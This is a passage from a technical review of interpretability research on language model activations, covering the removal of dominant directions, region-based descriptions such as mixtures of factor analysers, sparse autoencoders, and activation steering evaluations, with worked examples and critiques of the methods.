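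The paper also concludes that the original local structure fades. Its plots support this for word frequency, since the separate regions of common and rare words disappear. Mickus and Attieh propose that a fine-tuned model may instead learn new clusters that help with the task. Both could be true, and the drop after subtracting centroids doesn't settle the question, because subtracting them would do harm even in a smooth cloud of embeddings without clusters, as long as position in it depended on meaning.

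### An ordering by meaning in four decoders

*Meaning Contracts* (Godoy Ortiz, 2026) also tests global removal on recent decoders. Godoy Ortiz wrote 1,200 sentences in five languages to describe 40 properties from ten domains. "The object is hot" and "It has a very high temperature" describe the same property, while "The object is cold" describes another from the same domain. The study represents each sentence by the average of its token vectors.

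The test was whether cosine similarity ranks these sentences by meaning. A layer passes if sentences about the same property are the most similar on average, followed by sentences about different properties in the same domain, then sentences from different domains. This order must also hold across languages, so an English and a German sentence about hot objects must be more similar than two English sentences, one about a hot object and the other about a cold one. With the original vectors, only two layers passed, both in Gemma. The table shows the results after removal. The last two columns give the share of sentences for which the nearest of 40 candidates in another language described the same property, measured halfway through each model. Chance is 2.5%.

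| Model | Directions removed | Layers in order | Correct matches before | Correct matches after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 8 | 21% | 17.5% | 40.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5 | 59% | 22.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 5 | 76% | 34.6% | 72.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 5 | 19% | 22.0% | 33.0% |

In every model, the first additional layers passed after four removals. Four is also the largest number of dimensions that the averages of five languages can span. The edit may therefore work mainly by removing language identity, which Godoy Ortiz also sees as the main content of the leading directions. The match is not exact, because Pythia lost the ordering again after five and six removals. Subtracting each language's average from its sentences would test this explanation directly. That subtraction is the first half of the cluster-based edit, with languages as the clusters.

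The ordering also depends on the measure of distance. When Godoy Ortiz rescaled each direction by its variance, exact translations were still closest, but different descriptions of the same property were farther apart than sentences about different topics. Because the vectors represent whole sentences, the results don't show that removing dominant directions would order the occurrences of a single word by sense.

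A second experiment used increasingly specific phrases, such as "report", "audit report" and "environmental audit report". As the phrase became more specific, the vectors for different sentences containing it moved away from those for "report" and closer to each other. Both effects were stronger than for phrases that only add typical details, such as "written dated report". The difference in how tightly the vectors clustered persisted in 86% to 100% of layers after Godoy Ortiz removed five directions, so it doesn't depend on the strongest ones. However, each estimate of tightness is based on only 16 sentences.

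In current decoders, the strongest direction may have little to do with language or meaning. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten decoders. The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few positions in the text, often the first. Leaving out the first position reduced the direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Anyone removing a decoder's top direction should therefore check which tokens produce it.

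### Removal inside a running model

All the similarity scores above come from vectors that researchers edited after the model had computed them, so the edits can't change the model's output. Removing a direction while the model runs can change the output, because later layers then compute with the altered activation.

Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, removed dominant directions from a Llama 2 chat model's representations as it answered multiple-choice questions. Removing the top direction at layer 12 mostly changed the form of the answers, such as a stock opening phrase, and 87% of the answers kept the same content. In one example, removing the top three directions made the model discuss each option in turn. The same edit at layers 6 and 20 did not affect the final answers. A dominant direction that looks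 like a nuisance in extracted vectors can have a function in the model.

It is safer to choose directions by what they represent than by variance alone. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Steering beyond Language*, collected 1,500 sentences in 15 languages and subtracted the average of each set of translations from its members. Since translations share their meaning, the remaining differences mostly reflect language. The researchers found the 14 strongest directions in these differences at each layer and removed them from the last token's activation in the later layers of three decoders. On one test of matching translations, the score rose from 44 to 97. Lin and colleagues used the models only to produce sentence embeddings, so the experiment doesn't show how the edit would affect the text they write.

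## Splitting activations into regions and steering with them

Steering changes a model's output by altering its activations while it runs. Most steering methods add the same vector to every activation, assuming that a concept corresponds to one direction throughout the space. But if activations form regions with different internal structure, the right change may depend on where an activation lies. Several recent methods build on this idea, and the most fully developed one describes each activation by its region and its position within that region.

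### Concepts as directions

The usual assumption is known as the linear representation hypothesis. *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them* summarises it as the proposal that linear directions in activation space represent concepts. A common way to find such a direction is to collect activations from texts that express a concept and from texts that don't, average each set, and subtract one average from the other:

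v = μ_with − μ_without

x′ = x + αv

The researcher chooses the strength α. If the two averages are (5, 1) and (2, 0), then v is (3, 1), and a strength of 2 adds (6, 2) to every activation, wherever it lies.

*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) describes a further assumption, that the directions for different concepts are roughly at right angles, so that changing one concept leaves the others alone. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, found that this assumption often fails. They built 32 directions from pairs of opposites, such as beautiful and ugly, and compared the positions of 360 words along them with ratings from a survey of 1,750 people. In two Llama models, correlations ranged from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8, so the directions do capture meaning, but many of them point partly the same way. When the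 researchers steered a word along one direction, the model's judgements of it on other scales also changed, roughly in proportion to the cosine similarity between the directions. For example, a word steered towards "beautiful" also tended to become "soft".

Adding the same vector can also have different effects in different clusters. In the earlier example, the second coordinate depended on tense in the verb cluster and on topic in the punctuation cluster, so adding a vector along that coordinate would change the tense of the verbs and the topic of the punctuation marks.

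### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, which *ICA Lens* (2026) calls the dominant approach, learn a large dictionary of directions without labels. They describe each activation as a sum of a few of them:

x ≈ b + Σⱼ aⱼ fⱼ

Here fⱼ is a direction, aⱼ is its weight for this activation, and b is a constant vector that most versions include. Training keeps the sum close to the original activation while forcing most of the weights to zero. The dictionary has many more directions than the activation has dimensions. One public autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B has about 65,000 directions for activations with 2,304 dimensions. To steer, a researcher picks a direction whose description fits the target concept and adds a multiple of it to the activation.

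The directions may act locally in practice, although they apply everywhere in principle. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) trained ordinary autoencoders on artificial points along a circle, a sphere and a helix. The autoencoders covered each shape with several directions, each responding to one local piece. A concept with a curved structure like these would therefore be split across several dictionary entries, with no indication that the entries are related.

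*StefanHex's Shortform* compares public autoencoders with k-means, which represents each activation by the centroid of its cluster. K-means explained between 72% and 87% of the variance, and the autoencoders often explained more than 90%. Much of an autoencoder's success at reconstructing activations could therefore come from recording roughly which part of the space each activation is in.

### A centroid and a local offset

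Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, model regions explicitly with a mixture of factor analysers. Each region k has a centroid μₖ and a small set of its own directions, the columns of a matrix Wₖ. The model treats an activation in that region as the sum of three parts:

x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

The vector z holds the activation's coordinates along the local directions, and ε is random noise, independent in each dimension. The activations in a region then follow a bell-shaped distribution with this covariance:

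Cₖ = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ

Ψ holds the noise variance in each dimension and is the same for all regions. This form takes much less space than a full covariance matrix, which has about 8.4 million separate entries for Llama's 4,096 dimensions. Ten local directions need only 40,960 numbers.

To assign an activation to a region, the method computes each region's responsibility for it:

rₖ(x) = πₖ N(x; μₖ, Cₖ) / Σⱼ πⱼ N(x; μⱼ, Cⱼ)

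N is the height of the region's bell-shaped distribution at x, and πₖ is region k's share of all activations under the model. The responsibilities add up to 1. Unlike k-means, this rule uses the shape of each region as well as the distance to its centroid.

Suppose two equally common regions have centroids at (1, 2) and (7, 2), with a noise variance of 1 in both dimensions. The first has one local direction, (3, 0), so its variance is 10 horizontally and 1 vertically. The second has the local direction (0, 3), so its variance is 1 horizontally and 10 vertically. An activation at (5, 2) is 4 from the first centroid and 2 from the second, so k-means would assign it to the second. But the first region has a responsibility of 0.77 for the activation because it is stretched horizontally, towards the activation. The activation's estimated coordinate along the first region's direction is 1.2, which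 gives an offset of (3.6, 0). Adding this to the centroid gives (4.6, 2), and the method treats the remaining horizontal difference of 0.4 as noise.

The directions within a region are not unique. Rotating them within the subspace they span gives a different Wₖ but the same covariance, so the rotated set fits the data equally well. Shafran and colleagues therefore treat the subspace as the meaningful unit and advise against reading too much into any single local direction.

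### Training on two models

Twelve mixtures were trained on activations from two layers each of Gemma-2-2B (6 and 18) and Llama-3.1-8B (8 and 22), with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions and ten local directions per region. Each mixture started from k-means centroids computed on 4 million activations. Gradient descent then adjusted all the parameters to make 100 million activations from the Pile, a large collection of varied text, as probable as possible under the mixture. For the largest mixtures, this was an average of only about 3,000 activations per region.

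The table gives the mean squared error when each method reconstructs new activations from Wikipedia.

| Model and layer | k-means, 8,000 | Mixture, 8,000 | Mixture, 32,000 | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 6 | 1.265 | 0.896 | 0.800 | 0.592 |
| Gemma, 18 | 6.622 | 4.678 | 4.477 | 4.595 |
| Llama, 8 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.023 |
| Llama, 22 | 0.074 | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.038 |

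The autoencoders have the lower error with two exceptions, although the paper states that they do in all settings. In Gemma's layer 18, the largest mixture has slightly lower error. In Llama's layer 8, the autoencoder does worse than even k-means, which is odd enough to suggest a mismatch between the autoencoder and these activations.

Compared with k-means, the ten local directions in each region reduce the error by roughly a quarter to a third. That is a lot for ten directions out of thousands, but most of the variation within a region lies outside its ten-dimensional subspace, so the idea that activations vary in only a few ways within each region is a rough approximation at this setting.

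As with k-means, a good fit doesn't show that the regions are separate clusters, and neighbouring bell-shaped distributions can overlap. The method also depends on its training text. Shafran and colleagues warn that it may assign an unusual activation to the nearest region even when no region fits it well.

### What the regions contain

The researchers sampled 25 typical contexts from each of several hundred regions and had GPT-5-mini label each region as narrow (centred on one token or a fixed pattern) or broad (covering different tokens with a common theme). The labels seem reliable, since three people and the model agreed on all 29 regions in a sample.

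One narrow region in Llama centres on the word "National". Its local directions separate uses of the word, so one favours "League" and "Football" as the next words and another favours "Commission" and "Congress". A broad region covers genres of fiction, with local directions for fantasy, television series and spy stories.

Narrow regions are more common in Gemma, and broad ones in Llama. In both models, the share of narrow regions grows as the mixture has more regions, but most of Llama's are still broad even with 32,000 regions. Shafran and colleagues suggest that Gemma's activations group mainly by token and Llama's mainly by meaning, perhaps because the models differ in design. The models also differ in size, and two models are too few to tell which difference matters.

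Llama's broad regions are compatible with the finding that occurrences of one word form are nearly always each other's nearest neighbours in early and middle layers. A vocabulary has many more tokens than these mixtures have regions, so most regions must hold several words, each of which could still form a tight group. Broad regions would then show which word groups lie near each other, as the clusters in the BERT study did.

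GPT-5-mini also labelled the local directions as semantic or syntactic, using the contexts at each extreme. Directions in broad regions were more often semantic, while those in narrow regions were more often syntactic, reflecting features such as capital letters and punctuation. These labels are less certain, because on a sample of 58, the average agreement between people was only 0.29 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between the model and people was 0.44.

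Some themes extend over several regions. For 670 regions in the mixtures with 8,000 regions, GPT-5-mini judged whether each of the three nearest regions had the same theme. At least one did in 61% of cases, at least two in 36% and all three in 20%. In one neighbourhood, for example, separate regions covered happiness, surprise and other emotions.

Shafran and colleagues conclude that a concept may occupy a group of neighbouring regions rather than a single one. The result would be easier to interpret with a baseline, such as the share of randomly chosen regions that the judge considers to have the same theme. It also doesn't show whether the model divides emotions into parts. If emotions formed one smooth cloud, a method that places thousands of regions might split it into neighbouring pieces, and the judge would find a shared theme in those too.

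Another weakness is that the choice of neighbours depends on the coordinates of the activations. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, points out that an invertible linear change to these coordinates leaves a model's behaviour exactly the same if later computations compensate for it. Such a change can alter which centroids are nearest in Euclidean distance. The 61% is therefore specific to the coordinates these models learned, though this doesn't make the shared themes less real.

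### Two ways to steer

The two parts of the description allow two interventions. The first moves an activation towards a region's centroid, and the second adds an offset within the region's subspace:

towards the centroid: x′ = (1 − α)x + αμ

local offset: x′ = x + Wv

Here α lies between 0 and 1, and v sets how far to move along each local direction.

Moving an activation x towards a centroid μ means adding α(μ − x), so the change depends on where the activation starts. The table shows this for two activations and a centroid at (8, 2). Its last column shows the result of adding the same vector, (4, 1), to both, as ordinary steering or a local offset would.

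| Activation | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | Add (4, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (4, 1) | (8, 2) | (4, 1) |
| (6, 4) | (7, 3) | (8, 2) | (10, 5) |

With α = 0.5, the first activation moves by (4, 1) and the second by (1, −1). The second starts slightly to the left of the centroid and above it, so it moves a little right and down. Adding (4, 1) to the second activation instead would carry it past the centroid.

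But moving an activation towards a centroid also removes other information. The difference between the two activations shrinks from (6, 4) to (3, 2) at half strength and to zero at full strength, when both become the centroid. Any information that distinguished them, such as information about the rest of the sentence, is then lost. Adding the same vector to both leaves their difference unchanged. Shafran and colleagues used strengths between 0.15 and 0.80 in their steering tests, so between 20% and 85% of the original activation remained.

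Moving an activation towards a region's centroid often sets the broad theme of the next word, and adding a local offset narrows it. Moving towards the centroid of the fiction region, for example, makes words such as "thriller", "sitcom" and "fantasy" more likely. In another Llama region, the centroid raises the probability of words about superheroes in general, while one local direction does so for Superman and another for Batman's world. But the researchers also report that these offsets often work when the activation starts outside the region. A local direction that has the same effect elsewhere is acting as a global one, at least over part of the space.

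### Why adding a centroid works poorly

Shafran and colleagues also tried adding multiples of the centroids to activations in Gemma's layer 18. This gave an average steering score of 0.12 for 100 regions, compared with 0.24 when they moved activations towards the centroids. They see this as evidence that a centroid represents a location rather than a direction.

There is a simpler explanation. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measured the centroids of words in GPT-2 and Gemma-2 and found them far from the origin. In Gemma-2's deeper layers, a word's centroid was on average only 0.6 to 0.7 times as far from the overall centroid as the overall centroid was from the origin. At a ratio of 0.65, the part that all words share accounts for about 70% of a centroid's squared length:

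1 / (1 + 0.65²) = 0.70

Adding a raw centroid therefore mostly adds a vector unrelated to the chosen theme. Subtracting the overall average first would remove the part the centroids share, but Shafran and colleagues don't report trying this. If adding the adjusted centroids steered the model as effectively as moving activations towards a location does, the theme would behave like a direction.

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) found that activations from different languages lay in separate regions, and that adding a single vector was often enough to move between them. The paper computed the centroid of activations on Wikipedia text for each of several languages, then subtracted one centroid from another, which cancels whatever the languages share. Adding the difference between the Chinese and English centroids to activations from English text often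 made the model predict a Chinese character next.

### Locating facts about cities

The first formal test measures whether a method can find the part of an activation that determines a given fact. For example, replacing the part that represents a city's country with the same part from another city's activation should change the country the model gives but not the language. In a second task, which uses multiple-choice questions, the method must find the position of the correct answer in the list. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

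| Model | Information | Principal components | Sparse autoencoder | Mixture | Masking | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma | Answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
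| Llama | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama | Answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

Masking and distributed alignment search both use labels throughout. Masking selects among the activation's own dimensions, while distributed alignment search learns the best directions for the task. The mixture beats the autoencoder on all eight tasks and masking on five. It also narrowly beats distributed alignment search on the continents task.

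Shafran and colleagues repeated the Gemma tests with centroids alone to find out which part of the description matters. Accuracy hardly changed for continent (86%), language (64%) and country (59%), but it fell from 80% to 39% for answer position. The full mixture scores in the same range, between 36% and 47%, on this task in Gemma's layers before 17, where it evidently captures little of the relevant information. Centroids alone therefore seem to contain almost nothing about the answer's position.

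*The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) also suggests that centroids capture facts well. It grouped factual questions by the answer a model gave, such as a particular country, and computed a centroid for each answer. In the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the nearest centroid identified the model's answer to a new question 91% of the time, even when the centroids came from questions about different relations. The centroids matched the model's answers more closely than the correct answers.

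The test is less favourable to regions than the table suggests. Shafran and colleagues tested new mixtures rather than the large ones, with only 25 or 50 regions for the facts about cities and 100 or 250 for answer position. They trained these mixtures on the benchmark's own training questions, while the autoencoders were trained on general text, so the mixtures had the advantage of specialised data. They also report scores from the best layer and settings, which makes them a little too high.

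Second, a single factor analyser, which uses one centroid and one subspace for all activations, matched the mixture on the facts about cities. A global subspace therefore represents a city's continent as well as separate regions do.

Third, the answer-position task is weaker evidence for local structure in harder tasks than the paper suggests. The single factor analyser scored only 35% on this task in both models, but that analyser had no more directions than one region of the mixture, and therefore far fewer than the whole mixture. Principal components, which are also global, scored 78% in Gemma and 74% in Llama, where the mixture scored 71%. The task clearly needs more than a few global directions, but dividing the activations into regions doesn't seem necessary.

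### Steering towards a theme

The main steering test follows *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark that uses a language model to judge steered text. The model continues the words "I think that" while the researchers move its activations towards a centroid. They try about 15 strengths and generate eight continuations for each. GPT-4o-mini then rates every continuation from 0 to 2 for how well it expresses the concept and for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two at the best strength:

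score = 2 × concept × fluency / (concept + fluency)

The harmonic mean rises most when the weaker rating improves. If the concept rating is 0.2 and fluency is 1.0, the score is 0.33. Doubling the concept rating raises the score to 0.54, even if fluency drops to 0.85. The mixtures improved their scores in a similar way. In Gemma, their average fluency was between 0.84 and 0.90, lower than the autoencoders' 0.97 to 1.00, but their concept ratings were higher.

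For each method, Shafran and colleagues tested 250 centroids or directions in each of the two layers per model. The mixtures' median score was roughly double the autoencoders' in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, except in Llama's layer 8. They also beat the difference of means in most settings. Increasing the number of regions from 1,000 to 32,000 did not consistently improve the results.

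ReFT-r1, which learns a direction for each concept from labelled examples, did better than the mixtures. So did telling the model in the prompt which concept the following sentences would discuss. There is therefore little reason to use a mixture for this purpose if the intended topic is known in advance. Mixtures have the advantage of finding themes without being given them.

The scores are also low in absolute terms, and many centroids evidently steer weakly or not at all. In the trials with 100 regions and 100 autoencoder directions from Gemma's layer 18, the average scores were 0.24 for the mixture and 0.195 for the autoencoder. The standard deviations were about 0.2, so the difference is only about one and a half standard errors. The larger main test is better evidence that the mixture has an advantage.

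### Different targets and model judges

It's hard to tell how much of the mixtures' lead over the autoencoders comes from better steering, because each method had its own targets. Steering with a centroid counted as successful if the text matched a description of that centroid's region, while steering with an autoencoder direction counted if the text matched a published description of that direction. A broad target such as film genres is probably easier to hit than a narrow one, and a poor description lowers the score even if the steering works. The difference of means has the same problem, because its training examples were written to fit the autoencoders' descriptions. Testing every method on the same list of concepts would remove the confusion.

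*MAxBench* (2026) takes this approach. It trains its own mixture with 9,000 regions and uses labelled examples of a concept to choose one of them. It scores each region by its average responsibility for activations with the concept minus its average for activations without it, then picks the region with the highest score. A region with an average responsibility of 0.6 for sentences about emotions and 0.1 for other sentences scores 0.5. But choosing a single region may put the mixture at a disadvantage. If emotions are spread evenly over five regions, none can score above 0.2.

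Language models were also used in most steps of the steering test. One wrote the descriptions of the regions and another judged the text. People checked the labels for the regions and local directions, but not the steering scores. The judge may rate text more highly if it repeats words from the description, and moving towards a region full of those words would tend to produce such text. Choosing the best of 15 strengths by the same ratings also raises every method's score. This probably helps the autoencoders more, since the researchers tried each autoencoder direction both forwards and backwards.

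Researchers disagree about how well autoencoders steer. AxBench reported that even simple baselines outperform them. *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), a page of song lyrics about the argument, cites a reply with the claim in its title that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. So the size of the mixtures' lead may depend on how well the autoencoders were set up.

### Why 0.96 and 0.29 are hard to compare

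Shafran and colleagues also compared how much of each description people can understand. They split 50 activations per method into parts, labelled each part as interpretable or not, and weighted it by its length:

interpretable share = total length of interpretable parts / total length of all parts

The average was 0.96 for the mixture and 0.29 for the autoencoders. The researchers conclude that a mixture describes an activation with a few understandable parts, while an autoencoder uses many, most of them unclear from the context.

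The mixture has only two parts, a centroid and an offset, which is far fewer than the autoencoders have. That difference is useful, but the two figures measure different things. The centroid's description only has to fit the activation, and a broad description such as "film genres" fits many. For the offset, students judged whether the activation's nearest neighbours in the region shared a concept with it that the farthest points lacked. For the autoencoders, a language model judged whether the published description of each of dozens of directions related to the token. The mixture would probably score lower if each of its ten local directions needed a relevant description.

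Weighting by length also favours the mixture. If a centroid has length 10 and the offset length 3, the centroid alone gets a share of 0.77. Much of that length comes from a part shared by all centroids, which is unrelated to the particular word. Autoencoders usually keep such a shared part in the constant b, which the formula for their share leaves out. A fairer comparison would first subtract the overall average from the centroids, then take the two largest parts from each method and ask the same people the same question about all of them.

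### Other ways to use local structure

No independent group appears to have repeated the steering test, but several methods from 2025 and 2026 also go beyond single global directions, some by finding subspaces that apply everywhere. Huang and Hahn (2026), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, divide the whole space into subspaces for different aspects of the input. Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, replace an autoencoder's single directions with small groups of them, and find that most concepts in vision models have more than one dimension. Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* groups the directions of an existing autoencoder to recover curved structures in Llama 3.1 8B. These methods are consistent with Shafran and colleagues' view that a concept often needs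 more than one direction, but they don't require separate regions.

Other methods choose a steering direction based on where the activation lies. *IDEEA* (2026) runs k-means separately on activations with and without the desired behaviour, matches the two sets of clusters one to one, and picks one of the resulting directions for each token. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) groups partial solutions to reasoning problems into regions and keeps several directions for each region. It steers a new solution with the directions from the region that best matches it.

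*Curveball Steering* (2026) presents direct evidence that regions need different directions. It divided the activations for one behaviour into clusters and computed a steering vector for each. These vectors were far from the global vector and formed clusters too. But part of this result may come from the procedure. Suppose the starting activations lie at −1 or 1 on a coordinate unrelated to the behaviour, and the target activations average 0 on it. The cluster at −1 then gets a vector that adds 1 and the cluster at 1 gets a vector that subtracts 1, although the behaviour requires neither change. The evidence would be stronger if each cluster's vector steered new activations from that cluster better than the global vector does.

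### When many vectors act like one

The most careful test of local steering so far is by Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, and it examines a method called CHaRS. This method clusters toxic and non-toxic activations separately and pairs the clusters by optimal transport, which favours pairs that lie close together. Each toxic cluster i gets a displacement Dᵢ, from its centroid towards the non-toxic clusters it is paired with. An activation x then moves by a weighted average of the displacements, with more weight on nearby clusters:

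push(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) Dᵢ

Makarov proves that if each cluster's weight equals its share of the toxic activations, the weighted average of the clusters' displacements is exactly the ordinary difference of means, however the clusters are paired. Suppose one cluster holds 75% of the activations and has a displacement of (2, 0), while the other holds 25% and has a displacement of (−2, 4). The average is 0.75 × (2, 0) + 0.25 × (−2, 4) = (1, 1). A method that uses these weights for every activation adds (1, 1) to all of them, as it would without clusters. Clustering can change the result only if the weights depend strongly on each activation's location.

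With the default settings in the published code, all the clusters get nearly the same weight, because they are averages of whole texts and lie much closer to each other than to any single token. Makarov therefore built a more local version with 32 clusters of individual tokens and a much stronger preference for the nearest ones. The table compares three versions with the difference of means at the highest strength tested, using 3,000 prompts likely to produce toxic text. Negative figures mean less toxicity.

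| Version | Gemma-2-2B | Granite-3.1-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings, 4 clusters | +2% | +1% |
| Strongly local, 32 clusters | −39% | −61% |
| Nearly the same push everywhere, 32 clusters | −30% | −29% |

The strongly local version clearly beats the single vector. The version in the third row is built from the same 32 clusters but moves every activation in almost the same way. In Gemma, its result is not significantly different from the local version's, so much of the improvement there could come from finding a better global direction. In Granite, the local version does significantly better, so treating tokens differently may help, though the two versions also differ in whether they weight clusters by size.

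The toxicity scores come from a classifier trained on the same kind of comments that Makarov used to build the vectors. Two other classifiers confirmed the local version's advantage in Granite, but only one did in Gemma, and it showed a reduction of just 9%. With local steering, the text collapsed into repeated fragments at the highest strength when Makarov kept the strong preference for nearby clusters but used the default, much looser pairing between toxic and non-toxic clusters.

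A missing control that would help settle the matter is to average the pushes that the strongly local version gives to different tokens and add that single vector to every activation. If toxicity fell as far as before, the clusters would be useful for finding a good direction but unnecessary for applying it. The mixtures of factor analysers could be tested the same way, by averaging the changes that moving towards a centroid makes to many activations and adding that average to new ones.
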